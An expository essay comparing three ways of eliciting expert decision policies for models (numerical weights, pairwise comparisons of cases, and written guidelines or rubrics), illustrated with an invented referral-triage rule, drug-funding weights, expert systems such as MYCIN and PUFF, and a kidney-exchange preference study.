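# Eliciting expert knowledge for decision models through guidelines, pairwise comparisons or weights

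## Three ways to ask an expert how to decide

A decision model takes the description of a case and returns a decision, a score or a ranking. Examples include a bank's credit-scoring system and a program that sorts referral letters by urgency. Whoever builds such a model needs a standard for what the right decision is. Sometimes later events provide one, as when a borrower repays a loan or defaults. For many decisions that doctors or social workers make, no later event shows which choice was right, so the builder has to get the standard from experts. Decision analysts call this elicitation. An expert can give each factor a numerical weight, choose between two cases at a time, or write down which cases get which label and why.

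Medical triage, the sorting of patients by how soon a doctor must see them, shows why the records often aren't enough. Nobody can check afterwards how urgent a patient really was. *Performance of triage systems in emergency care*, a systematic review, therefore used death in the emergency department or admission to intensive care as proxies for high urgency, and discharge as a proxy for low urgency. The reviewers concede that these are imperfect. A patient with a severe allergic reaction, for example, may go home the same evening because somebody treated her at once. *Validity of the Manchester Triage System in emergency care* used a more detailed proxy based on vital signs, treatment and where the patient went next, but this relied on the judgement of the six specialists who put it together.

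De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, use the term "construct gap" for the general problem, which is the difference between what a decision is for and what the data contain. Their main case is a child-abuse hotline, where call workers decide which reports a social worker should investigate. The workers want to know whether the child is at risk, but the models in use predict only whether the child will be placed outside the home, so a family that needs help short of a removal can score low. If a call worker screens out a report, nobody visits, so what a visit would have found is missing from the data.

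Experts are an unreliable standard too. In *Automating the triage of rheumatology outpatient referrals* (Roberts, 2026), four rheumatologists sorted the same 20 invented referrals into five levels of urgency. All four picked the same level for only half of the referrals, though their choices were usually within one level of each other. For eight referrals, the agreed reference answer allowed either of two neighbouring levels. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that even when experts agree, they may do so because they share a mistaken belief or a bias, and the data alone can't rule that out. A model that decides as the experts do will copy their errors along with their skill, whichever way its builders question them.

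### What the expert gives

An expert's decision policy is how she gets from the facts of a case to a decision, whether or not she can put it into words.

A direct weight is a number that the expert assigns to a criterion (one factor or requirement that counts towards the decision) to show how much it counts. The model then combines the numbers, most simply by adding up the weights of the criteria that a case meets. This format is very compact, but experts don't much like it. In *Probability elicitation for belief networks*, a 2001 review of the related problem of getting probabilities from experts, Renooij notes that they dislike writing numbers because a number suggests an accuracy they feel they can't provide. *Elicitation of the parameters of a multi-criteria sorting model* (2026) points out that the meaning of a weight also depends on the model that will use it. An analyst therefore needs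 to settle how the model will use the weights before asking an expert for them.

In a pairwise comparison, an expert chooses between two cases, or between two answers from a model. For example, she sees two patients and picks the one who should go first, without giving a number or a reason. A statistical method such as the Bradley–Terry model can then turn many choices into a score for each case.

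A labelling guideline is a document that specifies which label a case gets under which conditions, with definitions, exceptions and examples. A guideline written as a list of criteria, each checked separately and usually worth a set number of points, is called a rubric. To write either one, the expert has to state her conditions instead of just applying them, clearly enough for somebody else to follow without her help.

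### One referral rule, three handovers

Suppose a doctor screens referrals by four findings, each present or absent: low oxygen, breathlessness, chest pain, and an abnormal ECG (the trace of the heart's electrical activity). Her rule is an invention for the sake of illustration, and nobody should treat patients by it:

*Urgent if (low oxygen AND breathlessness) OR (chest pain AND abnormal ECG).*

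Four yes-or-no findings make 16 possible patients. Four have the first pair of findings, four have the second, and one patient is in both groups, so the rule classifies seven patients as urgent and nine as not urgent.

When the doctor is asked for direct weights, she gives four numbers, say 30 for low oxygen, 20 for breathlessness, 20 for chest pain and 30 for the ECG. These may fairly reflect how seriously she takes each finding. But nobody could tell from them that low oxygen makes a patient urgent when it occurs with breathlessness and not when it occurs with chest pain alone.

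With pairwise comparisons, the expert chooses between two patients at a time. The 16 patients make 120 pairs. In 63 of these, one patient is urgent and the other isn't, so her rule determines the choice. In the other 57, both patients are urgent or neither is, so the rule doesn't favor either one. If she has to choose anyway, she will use some other criterion, perhaps that two alarming findings look worse than one, or choose more or less at random. The record doesn't show which of the 120 choices came from her rule.

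When asked for a guideline, the doctor writes down her rule, but she also has to specify what counts as low oxygen, whether breathlessness on the stairs counts or only breathlessness at rest, and what to do with a patient with chronic lung disease whose oxygen is always low. A useful guideline includes these details and a few worked examples, including a patient who looks urgent but isn't, with low oxygen and chest pain but a normal ECG and comfortable breathing. Of the three methods, only the guideline preserves the AND in her rule. It also depends entirely on her being right about that rule. If she actually sends through every patient with a sufficiently frightening ECG, with or without pain, even a clear guideline will be wrong.

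### Two confusions

The word "pairwise" can be confusing because decision analysts often use it for comparisons between criteria. The best-known method of that kind is the Analytic Hierarchy Process. Thomas Saaty introduced it in 1977, and *Multi-Criteria Decision-Making* (2025) works through it step by step. The analyst asks how much more important one criterion is than another, on a scale from 1 to 9. Comparing the four findings takes six questions, such as low oxygen against breathlessness and low oxygen against chest pain. The analyst puts the answers into a four-by-four matrix and computes a weight for each finding, using either an eigenvalue calculation or a simpler approximation that normalises the sums. Because the method produces weights, it counts here as an indirect way of asking for numbers.

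Adding to the confusion, the same method can also compare alternatives, but only on one criterion at a time. An employer with five candidates and four criteria would fill in four five-by-five matrices, one for experience, one for references and so on. In a pairwise comparison of cases, the expert instead looks at two whole candidates and picks one, and any weighing of the criteria stays in her head.

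The other confusion is over who applies a guideline. A person, called a labeller, may use it to label cases; the decision model then trains on those labels and may never receive the guideline as input. A grader, which is a model that checks another model's answers against written criteria, may also apply it, and this is how developers use rubrics to train language models. Or the decision model may apply the guideline itself, with the text included in its input for each decision.

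Roberts tested this last arrangement on 23 language models. Each model sorted the 20 referrals three times with a short prompt and three times with a longer one that added the clinic's expectations, which were to make patients wait as long as they safely can, disregard pain severity and psychosocial impact, and treat certain conditions as typical of certain levels. Larger models did better with the short prompt, but that advantage disappeared with the long one, and the variance in accuracy between models fell to about a fifth. The best models matched the experts' consensus on 18 of 20 cases. Roberts thinks the longer prompt supplied a triage policy that weaker models couldn't produce themselves. That seems likely, although the longer prompt also told the models to reason step by step, so we can't attribute the whole effect to the written policy. Looking up the diagnosis wasn't enough to sort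 every case, because in five cases the closest example in the prompt pointed to the wrong level. Two of these patients had a suddenly swollen joint, probably from crystals, but counted as emergencies because a doctor still had to rule out an infection. Some models still made the dangerous error of rating patients as less urgent than the experts did.

### From interviews to examples, and back to writing

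Written rules are the oldest of these formats in artificial intelligence. The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s were programs that stored a specialist's knowledge as a long list of if–then rules, separate from the code that applied them. In *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, Feigenbaum (1977) describes how a "knowledge engineer" interviewed the specialist, turned the answers into rules, tested the rules on cases and took the mistakes back to the specialist.

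*Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter by the builders of MYCIN, a program for diagnosing infections and recommending drugs, describes a routine for getting rules from an expert. The expert proposes a rule, and the engineer enters it and reruns old cases to check that the program still handles them correctly. They discuss any failures, then the expert tries new cases until something goes wrong, and they start again. A typical rule was roughly that if the organism is a gram-negative rod, grows without oxygen, came from the blood and probably entered through the gut, then it is probably a bacteroides. The program then asked how certain this was on a scale of 1 to 10, and the user typed 9. So even a rule-based system needed numbers from its experts. Getting those numbers was one of the difficulties, because some experts wanted to see similar rules already in the program before they would put a certainty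 on a new one. This conflicted with the builders' hope that each rule could stand alone.

Asking an expert for rules could work well. PUFF, a program for interpreting lung-function tests, used 55 rules that Feigenbaum's colleagues drew from one specialist in under 50 hours of conversation about 100 selected cases. No textbook contained these rules. On 150 further cases, the program's diagnoses agreed with those of experts about 90 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the disease and how strictly a match was defined. This is evidence that the engineers had captured how an expert read the tests, but it does not show that the readings were correct.

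Feigenbaum came to regard acquiring knowledge as "the bottleneck problem" of the field. He thought the specialist "knows more than he is aware of knowing" and so leaves things out without meaning to. Interviews are also slow. Quinlan (1986), in *Induction of Decision Trees*, puts their usual yield at a few rules per person per day, when a complex task might need hundreds or thousands. At three a day, one person would need well over a year of working days to produce a thousand rules.

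Michie (1985), in *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*, thought the trouble went deeper than speed. Tests in his Edinburgh laboratory had persuaded him that the more complex a skill is, the smaller the share of it that an expert can state. Yet the same experts train apprentices, and they do it mostly with well-chosen examples. So let the expert decide cases, he argued, and let a program work out the rules. (His laboratory had developed software for doing this, which was on sale, so he had a stake in the answer.)

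Quinlan's program ID3, for example, takes labelled cases and builds a decision tree, a sequence of questions that ends in a label. At each step it picks the question that most reduces the uncertainty about the label, measured in bits. If it is given all 16 patients from the referral example with the doctor's labels, the uncertainty starts at 0.99 bits. Each of the four findings reduces it by the same amount, about 0.11 bits, so the program has to break a tie. Suppose it starts with low oxygen. Among the patients who have it, breathlessness is by far the best next question, because every patient with both is urgent. The program uses chest pain and the ECG only for the remaining patients. The finished tree is equivalent to the doctor's rule, which she never had to state.

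Michie's strongest evidence is his account of a 1970s experiment by Chilausky, Jacobsen and Michalski on 19 soybean diseases. Jacobsen, a plant pathologist, supplied rules in interviews. They correctly diagnosed 83 per cent of 376 new cases, and 93 per cent after much revision. Rules that a program induced from 307 diagnosed cases got all but one of the new cases right, and Jacobsen adopted them for his own use. The program could overtake him because it learned from confirmed diagnoses. With urgent referrals, however, the labels are the doctor's own decisions, so a program that learned from them perfectly would only match her.

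Later developers expanded the examples they collected from labels to include preferences. Someone who can't define a good answer can often still tell which of two is better, and these comparisons became a standard part of training language models. Developers then returned to written criteria because a language model can work from ordinary prose, whereas MYCIN's engineers had to translate every sentence into the program's fixed vocabulary.

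Experts still test their rules against cases. In *Construction and Elicitation of a Black Box Model*, Ventos, Braun and colleagues (2020) modeled bidding in the card game bridge. They had experts write 17 rules for when a player would make a certain high opening bid and three for when an opponent would double it. The experts corrected the rules by looking at computer-generated deals, including some that the rules had excluded, perhaps wrongly.

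### What to ask of each method

The methods differ in what they record. The doctor's four weights, her choices and her written rule could all come from the same morning's work, but each would give a builder a different kind of data to train on.

Each method can lose information without anyone noticing. A list of weights can look complete even if it omits a requirement that two conditions hold together. Pairwise comparisons don't show which choices the doctor made at random, and written guidelines leave out habits she has never noticed in herself.

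Renooij repeats the advice that an interview for eliciting probabilities shouldn't last more than an hour, and warns that the careful methods are too slow when a model needs hundreds of numbers. Having several specialists judge the same case is also expensive, which is partly why De-Arteaga and colleagues used past decisions. Records of past decisions often contain only one expert's decision per case.

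The way an expert's knowledge is collected also affects what an examiner can check later. Suppose the trained model marks a patient with low oxygen and breathlessness as urgent. An examiner who has only the doctor's past choices can check whether the model agrees with her on new pairs. An examiner who has her written rule can remove the breathlessness, keep everything else the same, and see whether the model still marks the patient as urgent.

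## Direct weights

Most methods that ask experts for numbers put them into the same formula, the additive model. It gives each case x a total score:

V(x) = w₁v₁(x₁) + w₂v₂(x₂) + … + wₙvₙ(xₙ) = Σ wᵢvᵢ(xᵢ)

Here n is the number of criteria, and xᵢ is the case's level on criterion i, in units such as months or dollars. The function vᵢ converts xᵢ to a score from 0 for the worst level to 1 for the best. The weight wᵢ is the most that criterion i can add to the total score, and the weights add up to 1.

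Suppose a hospital committee is choosing which new cancer drugs to fund based only on extra months of life, serious side effects and cost, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The drugs add 1 to 6 months, cause serious side effects in 5 to 20 per cent of patients, and cost $10,000 to $30,000 per patient. Scores on each criterion rise in a straight line from 0 for the worst value in the range to 1 for the best. A drug that adds 4 months, causes serious side effects in 8 per cent of patients and costs $25,000 then scores 0.6, 0.8 and 0.25. Its weighted total is (0.5 × 0.6) + (0.3 × 0.8) + (0.2 × 0.25) = 0.59. The committee can rank the drugs by their totals or fund every drug above a cut-off.

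The formula requires a condition that Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1997) call mutual preferential independence in *On the convergence of multiattribute weighting methods*. For example, how the committee trades side effects against cost must not depend on how many months the drug adds. Analysts often assume the condition holds, and the referral rule shows what happens when it doesn't.

### Getting the numbers

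In direct rating, a committee member rates the importance of each criterion separately, say from 0 to 100. If she rates three criteria 90, 70 and 40, the analyst divides each rating by their sum, 200, to get weights of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20. In point allocation, she has 100 points to divide among the criteria, so she can give more to one only by taking some from another.

Swing weighting starts from an imaginary drug at the worst level on every criterion. It adds one month of life, harms 20 per cent of patients and costs $30,000. The analyst asks the expert which single criterion she would most like to move to its best level. She picks months of life, so the move from 1 month to 6 gets 100 points. Next she picks side effects and decides that going from 20 to 5 per cent is worth 60 per cent as much, so that move gets 60 points. The drop in cost gets 40. Dividing each score by the total of 200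 gives the weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 used above.

In the Analytic Hierarchy Process, with its scale from 1 to 9, she says that months of life are slightly more important than side effects (3) and strongly more important than cost (5), and that side effects are slightly more important than cost (3). The analyst enters each answer in a matrix, with its reciprocal in the mirror-image cell:

| | Months of life | Side effects | Cost |
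|---|---|---|---|
| Months of life | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Side effects | 1/3 | 1 | 3 |
| Cost | 1/5 | 1/3 | 1 |

The weights are the matrix's principal eigenvector, which is the list of numbers that keeps its proportions when the matrix multiplies it. With three criteria, taking the cube root of the product of each row and dividing it by the sum of the three roots gives exactly the same weights. The roots are 2.47, 1 and 0.41, so the weights are 0.64, 0.26 and 0.10.

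Her answers are slightly inconsistent. If months count three times as much as side effects, and side effects three times as much as cost, then months should count nine times as much as cost, but she said five. The consistency ratio measures this inconsistency. When answers are perfectly consistent, the eigenvector's eigenvalue, λ, equals the number of criteria, n, but here it is 3.039 instead of 3. The analyst computes (λ − n)/(n − 1), which is about 0.02, and divides it by 0.58, the average for randomly filled three-by-three matrices. The ratio is about 0.03, and Saaty's usual rule accepts anything up to 0.1. If she had said that cost was strongly more important than months, her answers would have been circular and the ratio would have been about 1.6.

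A low ratio only means that her answers agree with each other. Lázár and Kocsor, in *An application of ranking methods*, found that people could compare criteria quite consistently and still rank things in a way that other weights predicted better. The analyst also chooses which numbers the words stand for. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen tried a "balanced" scale on which "strongly more important" means 2.33 instead of 5. With two criteria, the same answer gives weights of 0.83 and 0.17 on the standard scale and 0.70 and 0.30 on the balanced one.

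The methods also differ in how many questions the expert has to answer. In *Comparison of weighting methods used in multicriteria decision analysis frameworks in healthcare*, Németh, Molnár and colleagues (2019) count, for n criteria, n questions for direct rating, 2(n − 1) for a method that combines swing weighting with ratio judgements, and n(n − 1)/2 for the full Analytic Hierarchy Process. For 14 criteria that makes 14, 26 and 91 questions. They think direct rating, the quickest method, is also the most open to bias, though they base this partly on their own experience.

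### A weight needs a range

Whether months of life matter more than cost depends on how many months and how much money are being compared. In the swing example, a difference of five months has a weight of 0.5, so each month is worth 0.1. Suppose the committee drops some drugs from the list, and the remaining ones all add between 4 and 5 months. The score for months now goes from 0 to 1 over a single month. To value a month as she did before, the committee member has to give months a weight of 0.1, against 0.3 and 0.2 for the other two criteria. Rescaled to add up to 1, the weights are about 0.17, 0.50 and 0.33. The weight for months has fallen from a half to a sixth, although her preferences haven't changed. If she keeps it at a half, each month counts five times as much as before.

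An attribute's weight should depend on the range of values it covers. Hobbs (1980), in *A Comparison of Weighting Methods in Power Plant Siting*, complained that analysts paid too little attention to this, but people find it hard to act on. Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, varied the ranges in two experiments. When people rated importance directly, their weights did not change with the range. Swing weights did change, and so did trade-off weights, which people set by adjusting one of two imaginary options until they like both equally. Both changed less than they should have.

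Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, collects results on how much weights adjust to attribute ranges, using an index where 0 means no adjustment and 1 means full adjustment. Fischer's direct ratings score 0.12, his swing weights 0.62 and his trade-off weights between 0.63 and 0.78. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993) tested two other methods in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, and the average was 0.34. *An investigation of the range sensitivity of attribute weight* reports that weights from the Analytic Hierarchy Process adjust significantly less than swing or trade-off weights, as expected if the analyst asks which criterion is more important without mentioning a range.

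Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt, in *Are importance weights sensitive to the range of alternatives*, concluded from two experiments that people already have a plausible range in mind and see no reason to change their weights when a few options are added or removed. The weights in these results may therefore be sensible for that range. But the formula is still wrong, because it multiplies a weight meant for one range by a score computed over another.

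Monat shows how wrong direct weights can be with an example of three cars that cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. The buyer cares mostly about price and gives it a weight of 0.7. Because the price scale runs from the most expensive car to the cheapest, a $200 difference covers the whole scale, and the cheapest car, a Cavalier, wins even though it is worst or tied for worst on everything else. The Cavalier still beats the Accord by 5.07 to 4.94 if the buyer partly adjusts the weight to the price range, with an index of 0.62, about what Fischer found for swing weights.

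Monat's remedy is to let people keep their general sense of importance and to fix the scale instead. The buyer names a price she would call excellent, say $12,000, and one she would call terrible, say $20,000, and the three cars then score almost the same on price. He tried this with similar cars on 42 students and staff at his university, and all of them ranked the Accord first. With swing weights, 41 did, but six also ranked the Cavalier above the middle car, a Saturn. Monat counts that as an error. I'm not sure it is, since the Cavalier was $100 cheaper and only slightly worse.

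### How much the choice of technique matters

Nobody can check a weight against its true value, so researchers compare the techniques with one another. van Til, Groothuis-Oudshoorn and colleagues (2014), in *Does technique matter*, asked 60 students in the Netherlands and Canada to imagine that they were deciding which medical innovations a health system should pay for. Each student weighted 14 criteria, among them the severity of the disease, safety and the effect on the budget. All 60 rated the criteria on a five-point scale. Each also used a second method, with 15 students per method:

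- ranking the criteria and then allocating points
- comparing criteria in pairs, as in the Analytic Hierarchy Process
- best–worst scaling, which means picking the most and least important of four criteria, 12 times over
- the same five-point scale with the criteria sorted into groups

The researchers thought 91 comparisons were too many to ask for, so the students who compared criteria in pairs also worked within groups of criteria.

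The researchers then combined the weights with performance scores from an earlier study of growth hormone for Turner syndrome. The technique made almost no difference at the group level, where the treatment's average value was between 45.2 and 46.6 per cent of the maximum with every technique. But the weights that the same student gave with two techniques had an average correlation of only 0.43 to 0.66. Students who compared criteria in pairs spread their weights the most, and their values for the treatment ranged from 38 to 59 per cent, compared with 43 to 47 per cent for best–worst scaling.

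The group result is weaker than it looks because the average weights all lay between about 0.04 and 0.12, so the total was never far from a plain average of the 14 scores. The order of the criteria did change, with public health interest coming third for the students who rated criteria in groups and 13th for those who ranked them, although these were different students. The study included only one treatment, so we can't tell from it whether another technique would have made a committee choose differently.

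Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen examined whether the weighting method affects choices. Their 407 participants, mostly students, each named three jobs they might take and up to five criteria, then weighted the criteria by five methods. For 69 per cent of them, the same job came first every time. For the rest, the method could decide which job came first, even with only three options. The researchers attributed the differences in weights largely to the numbers people use, since with each method people tend to use a limited set, such as multiples of ten.

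Some of the disagreement may have nothing to do with the technique, because people also give different answers when they face the same question twice. Bottomley and Doyle (2001), in *A comparison of three weight elicitation methods*, measured this inconsistency for three rating methods. The first, direct rating, had done better than point allocation in an earlier comparison. In the second, Max100, people give the most important criterion 100 and rate the others against it. In the third, Min10, they give the least important criterion 10 and work upwards. When the researchers applied each person's two sets of weights to simulated options, the two sets led to the same choice 91 per cent of the time with Max100, 87 per cent with direct rating and 75 per cent with Min10. People also liked Min10 least. It seems better to start with the most important criterion, as swing weighting also does.

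A builder who averages the judgments of a large panel can therefore worry less about the elicitation technique than one who relies on a single specialist, as the builders of PUFF did for their rules.

### No weights can express the referral rule

Better questions won't help if the expert's policy doesn't fit the formula. The doctor's referral rule is such a policy. Let O, B, C and E be the weights of low oxygen, breathlessness, chest pain and an abnormal ECG, and let T be the cut-off, so that a patient is urgent when her total is at least T. Four patients with two findings each are enough to show the problem:

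- low oxygen and breathlessness is urgent, so O + B ≥ T
- chest pain and abnormal ECG is urgent, so C + E ≥ T
- low oxygen and chest pain is not urgent, so O + C < T
- breathlessness and abnormal ECG is not urgent, so B + E < T

Adding the first two lines gives O + B + C + E ≥ 2T. Adding the last two gives O + B + C + E < 2T. These can't both be true, so no combination of weights and cut-off reproduces her rule. The proof holds even if the weights aren't positive or don't add up to 1. With the weights she gave earlier, 30, 20, 20 and 30, all four patients score 50.

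An additive model can classify at most 15 of the 16 possible patients correctly. Weights of 30 for low oxygen, 30 for breathlessness, 20 for chest pain and 20 for the ECG, with a cut-off of 60, achieve this. The patient they misclassify has only chest pain and an abnormal ECG. A builder who saw only the 94 per cent accuracy might be satisfied with this model, even though it would send home a patient who may be having a heart attack.

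The standard reply is to add interaction terms, which are extra criteria that count only when two or more findings occur together. With a cut-off of one point, a model follows the doctor's rule exactly if it gives one point to low oxygen with breathlessness, one point to chest pain with an abnormal ECG, and nothing to the single findings.

But somebody has to know which interactions to add. Four findings allow 11 of them, counting pairs, triples and all four together. Fourteen criteria allow 91 pairs and 16,369 interactions in all, and no expert will answer questions about each. If the doctor can name the two pairs that matter, she has already told the builder her rule, and the points add nothing. If she can't, the builder has to look for them in her decisions on actual cases, so a list of weights isn't enough.

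### When rough weights are good enough

The psychologist Robyn Dawes made the best-known argument that exact weights are usually unnecessary. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) compared human judges with additive formulas in five studies. Statisticians normally use regression to choose the weights that best fit known outcomes. Dawes also tried equal weights, and random weights that made each criterion count in the right direction. He first put all the criteria on a common statistical scale, because adding raw test scores to raw grade averages would make no sense. The table gives the correlation between prediction and outcome, where 1 is perfect.

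| What they predicted | Judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades (judges in Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Students' grades (judges in Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings by teachers | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Values of ellipses in a laboratory task | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – |

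Equal weights beat the average judge every time, and regression in three of the four studies that allow the comparison. Even random weights did at least as well as the judges. According to Dawes, regression needs 15 to 20 cases per criterion before its weights do better than equal ones.

Dawes argues that experts are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find, so the trick is to "know what variables to look at and then know how to add". In one study, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, coded what they saw and rated how severe the disease was. The overall ratings didn't predict how long the patients lived, but a formula that used the doctors' codings did.

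Experts can disagree widely about weights and still produce similar scores. Suppose X and Y are unrelated criteria, and one expert scores options as X + 2Y while another uses 2X + Y. They disagree by a factor of four about the relative weights, yet their scores have a correlation of 0.80. Many different sets of weights are close enough to the best set to give nearly the same ranking, which decision analysts call a flat maximum.

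This fails when the criteria are negatively correlated. If X and Y have a correlation of −0.8, the same two scores have a correlation of zero. Funding decisions can easily involve such criteria. Once a committee has excluded every drug that is both less effective and more expensive than another, the more effective of the remaining drugs tend to cost more, so the choice between them depends on the weights.

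Dawes also requires that a higher value on each criterion predict a better outcome regardless of the others. A high dose that helps an adult but harms a child breaks this condition, and no single weight for the dose can be right for both. Milder interactions reduce accuracy less. In the last study, the value of an ellipse was a sum of products, ij + jk + ik, with no separate term for any criterion, but equal weights still reached 0.97 because raising any criterion always raised the value.

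The referral rule is a mild case in this sense because an extra finding never makes a patient less urgent. If all 16 patients are equally common, the number of findings has a correlation of 0.76 with the doctor's decisions, which is higher than any figure in the table from outside the laboratory. Dawes defends correlation as a measure because most social choices involve picking the best few from a list, and he has a good case for that purpose. But a triage model has to classify each patient correctly, and it can have a high correlation while missing every patient who has only chest pain and an abnormal ECG.

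He also had measured outcomes to check against in these studies. Many model builders turn to experts because they have no such measurements. He recommends rough weights in that situation too, but the evidence for doing so is indirect. Equal weights can't make up for a criterion that the expert forgot to mention.

### What an examiner can see

A major advantage of weights is that anyone can calculate the trade-offs. In the swing example, an extra month of life and a saving of $10,000 are each worth 0.1, so the committee has valued an extra month for one patient at $10,000. A member who finds that too low can say so before the model is used. The points in a rubric allow the same calculation.

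Weights can also separate disputes about values from disputes about facts. Dawes describes a case in which the Denver police wanted a new bullet and civil liberties groups objected. The researchers Hammond and Adelman had policymakers name the criteria that mattered to them (stopping power, injury and danger to bystanders) and had ballistics experts rate the bullets on each. The policymakers couldn't agree on weights, so the researchers weighted the criteria equally and found a bullet that was better than the old one on all three. The city adopted it.

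An examiner can't tell from the weights when they apply. For example, the doctor gives 30 points to an abnormal ECG but ignores it in a patient whose ECG has looked the same for ten years. The weights also don't include her reason for worrying about an abnormal ECG, so an examiner who meets a patient she never considered has only the total to go on.

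## Pairwise comparisons of cases

An expert who chooses between whole cases doesn't have to say how much each criterion counts, so the builder of the decision model has to infer this from her choices, using a statistical model of how people choose.

### From choices to scores

The usual model is Bradley–Terry. It gives each case a hidden score, its utility u, and assumes that people choose the better case more reliably the further apart the two utilities are:

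P(a over b) = sigmoid(u(a) − u(b)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(a) − u(b)))

When two cases have equal utilities, people are equally likely to choose either one. When the utilities differ by 1, people choose the better case about 73 per cent of the time, rising to 88 per cent for a gap of 2 and 95 per cent for a gap of 3. These probabilities depend only on the gap, so adding the same number to every utility doesn't change them, and analysts usually fix the zero point by making the utilities add up to zero. Zermelo published the model in 1929, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, according to *Bayesian Bradley-Terry Framework for Ranking Multi-Indicator Entities* (2026).

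Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, show how the fitting works with three imaginary patients, a, b and c. For each pair, 100 people choose which patient should receive a kidney: 63 choose a over b, 72 choose a over c, and 58 choose b over c. The best-fitting utilities are about 0 for a, −0.56 for b and −0.92 for c, which predict 64, 71 and 59. The match is imperfect because the model has to fit three percentages by adjusting only two gaps between utilities. If most people preferred a to b, b to c and c to a, no utilities could reproduce their choices.

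The Thurstone–Mosteller model is closely related to the Bradley–Terry model. In both, a person perceives each case's utility with random error and picks whichever case seems better at that moment. Thurstone–Mosteller uses normally distributed errors, while the Bradley–Terry formula follows from errors with the slightly lopsided Gumbel distribution, as Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) explain in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*. On a matched scale, the two models' choice probabilities never differ by more than about one percentage point, so the choice between them rarely matters.

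A separate utility for each case is no help with a new patient. The builder therefore makes the utility depend on the description of the case, most simply through a weighted sum like the one in the additive model. The formula becomes

P(a over b) = sigmoid(w₁(a₁ − b₁) + w₂(a₂ − b₂) + … + wₙ(aₙ − bₙ))

and a computer looks for the weights that make the recorded choices most probable. This is ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the two cases. Suppose an expert picks a patient who would gain ten more years of life over an otherwise identical one 73 per cent of the time. The gap is 1, so each year is worth 0.1. If she picks a patient with a young child over an identical patient without one 88 per cent of the time, the child is worth 2, or as much as 20 years. Nobody had to ask her for that exchange rate.

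Developers of language models replace the weighted sum with a neural network that takes a question and an answer and returns a score, u. For each pair of answers, the training procedure computes the loss −log sigmoid(u(chosen) − u(rejected)). The loss is 0.31 if the chosen answer scores one point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores one point lower. Lowering the total loss over many pairs produces a reward model, whose scores developers can use to train another model. A network can represent conditions and thresholds that a weighted sum can't, but nobody can read them directly from its parameters.

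### Why builders like choices

Pairwise comparisons are quick, and the expert doesn't need to be able to explain how she decides. In the experiments in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), people typically took five or six seconds to choose between two kidney patients. Participants in Freedman and colleagues' study took seven minutes on average to complete a survey of 28 such pairs.

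People may also agree more easily on a comparison than on a label. In *Accurate, Data-Efficient Learning from Noisy, Choice-Based Labels for Inherent Risk Scoring*, Huang and Perez (2018) worked with money laundering investigators. Each investigator has a different idea of what counts as "high" risk, so their labels are inconsistent even when they would rank customers the same way. Asking which of two customers is riskier avoids this problem.

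Pairwise choices also don't show where high risk begins. One doctor may consider seven of 16 patients urgent and another only two, yet both may put the patients in the same order and so make the same choices. A triage model needs that cut-off, so its builder has to get it another way.

### Two rules, one record

Suppose one doctor follows the full referral rule and another knows only its first half, *urgent if low oxygen AND breathlessness*, and not the half about chest pain and an abnormal ECG. Of the 16 possible patients, 12 don't have both chest pain and an abnormal ECG. The two rules agree on all 66 pairs of these patients, so a builder who collected every choice from one doctor still couldn't tell which rule she follows. A model that had learned only the shorter rule would pass any test made from these pairs.

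The two rules can give different results only for patients with chest pain and an abnormal ECG. Even then, the results are the same if the patient also has low oxygen and breathlessness, because both rules classify her as urgent. If the rules give different results for one referral in 50, about 96 of every 100 randomly drawn pairs won't include such a patient.

Even when the right patient appears, a single choice may not distinguish the two doctors, because their rules don't rank the patients in opposite orders in any of the 120 possible pairs. In 27 pairs, the full rule ranks one patient above the other and the shorter rule ranks them equally. If the second doctor breaks these ties by picking the patient with more findings, she makes the same choice as the first doctor in 23 of the 27 pairs. Asking whether a patient with only chest pain and an abnormal ECG is urgent would distinguish the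 doctors immediately.

However many choices the builder collects, a linear utility can't represent the full rule, for the same reason that direct weights can't. When fitted to all 63 choices that the rule determines, it gives the four findings equal weights, predicts 55 choices correctly and gives each case a 50% chance of being chosen in the other eight.

A model with a separate utility for each case can also put all cases on one scale only if a chain of comparisons links them, as *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) explains. If a cardiologist compares only heart patients and a lung specialist compares only lung patients, the model cannot estimate from their choices how urgent one group is relative to the other. Comparing a few heart patients with lung patients would help, but *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) notes that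 the estimates can be unstable when such links are sparse.

### Choosing who gets a kidney

Some patients who need a kidney have a willing donor whose kidney isn't compatible. A kidney exchange lets such pairs swap donors, and an algorithm looks for the set of swaps that helps the most patients. Often several sets help equally many patients, and Freedman and colleagues used people's choices to break these ties.

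The researchers first asked 100 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, which characteristics a kidney policy morally ought to consider. The most common answers were age, health problems that people are thought to control, and other health problems. The researchers gave each characteristic two values: 30 or 70 years old, one alcoholic drink a month or five a day, and no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. Combining these values gave eight patient profiles, which form 28 pairs. Another 289 people chose between the patients in every pair, making 8,092 choices in total.

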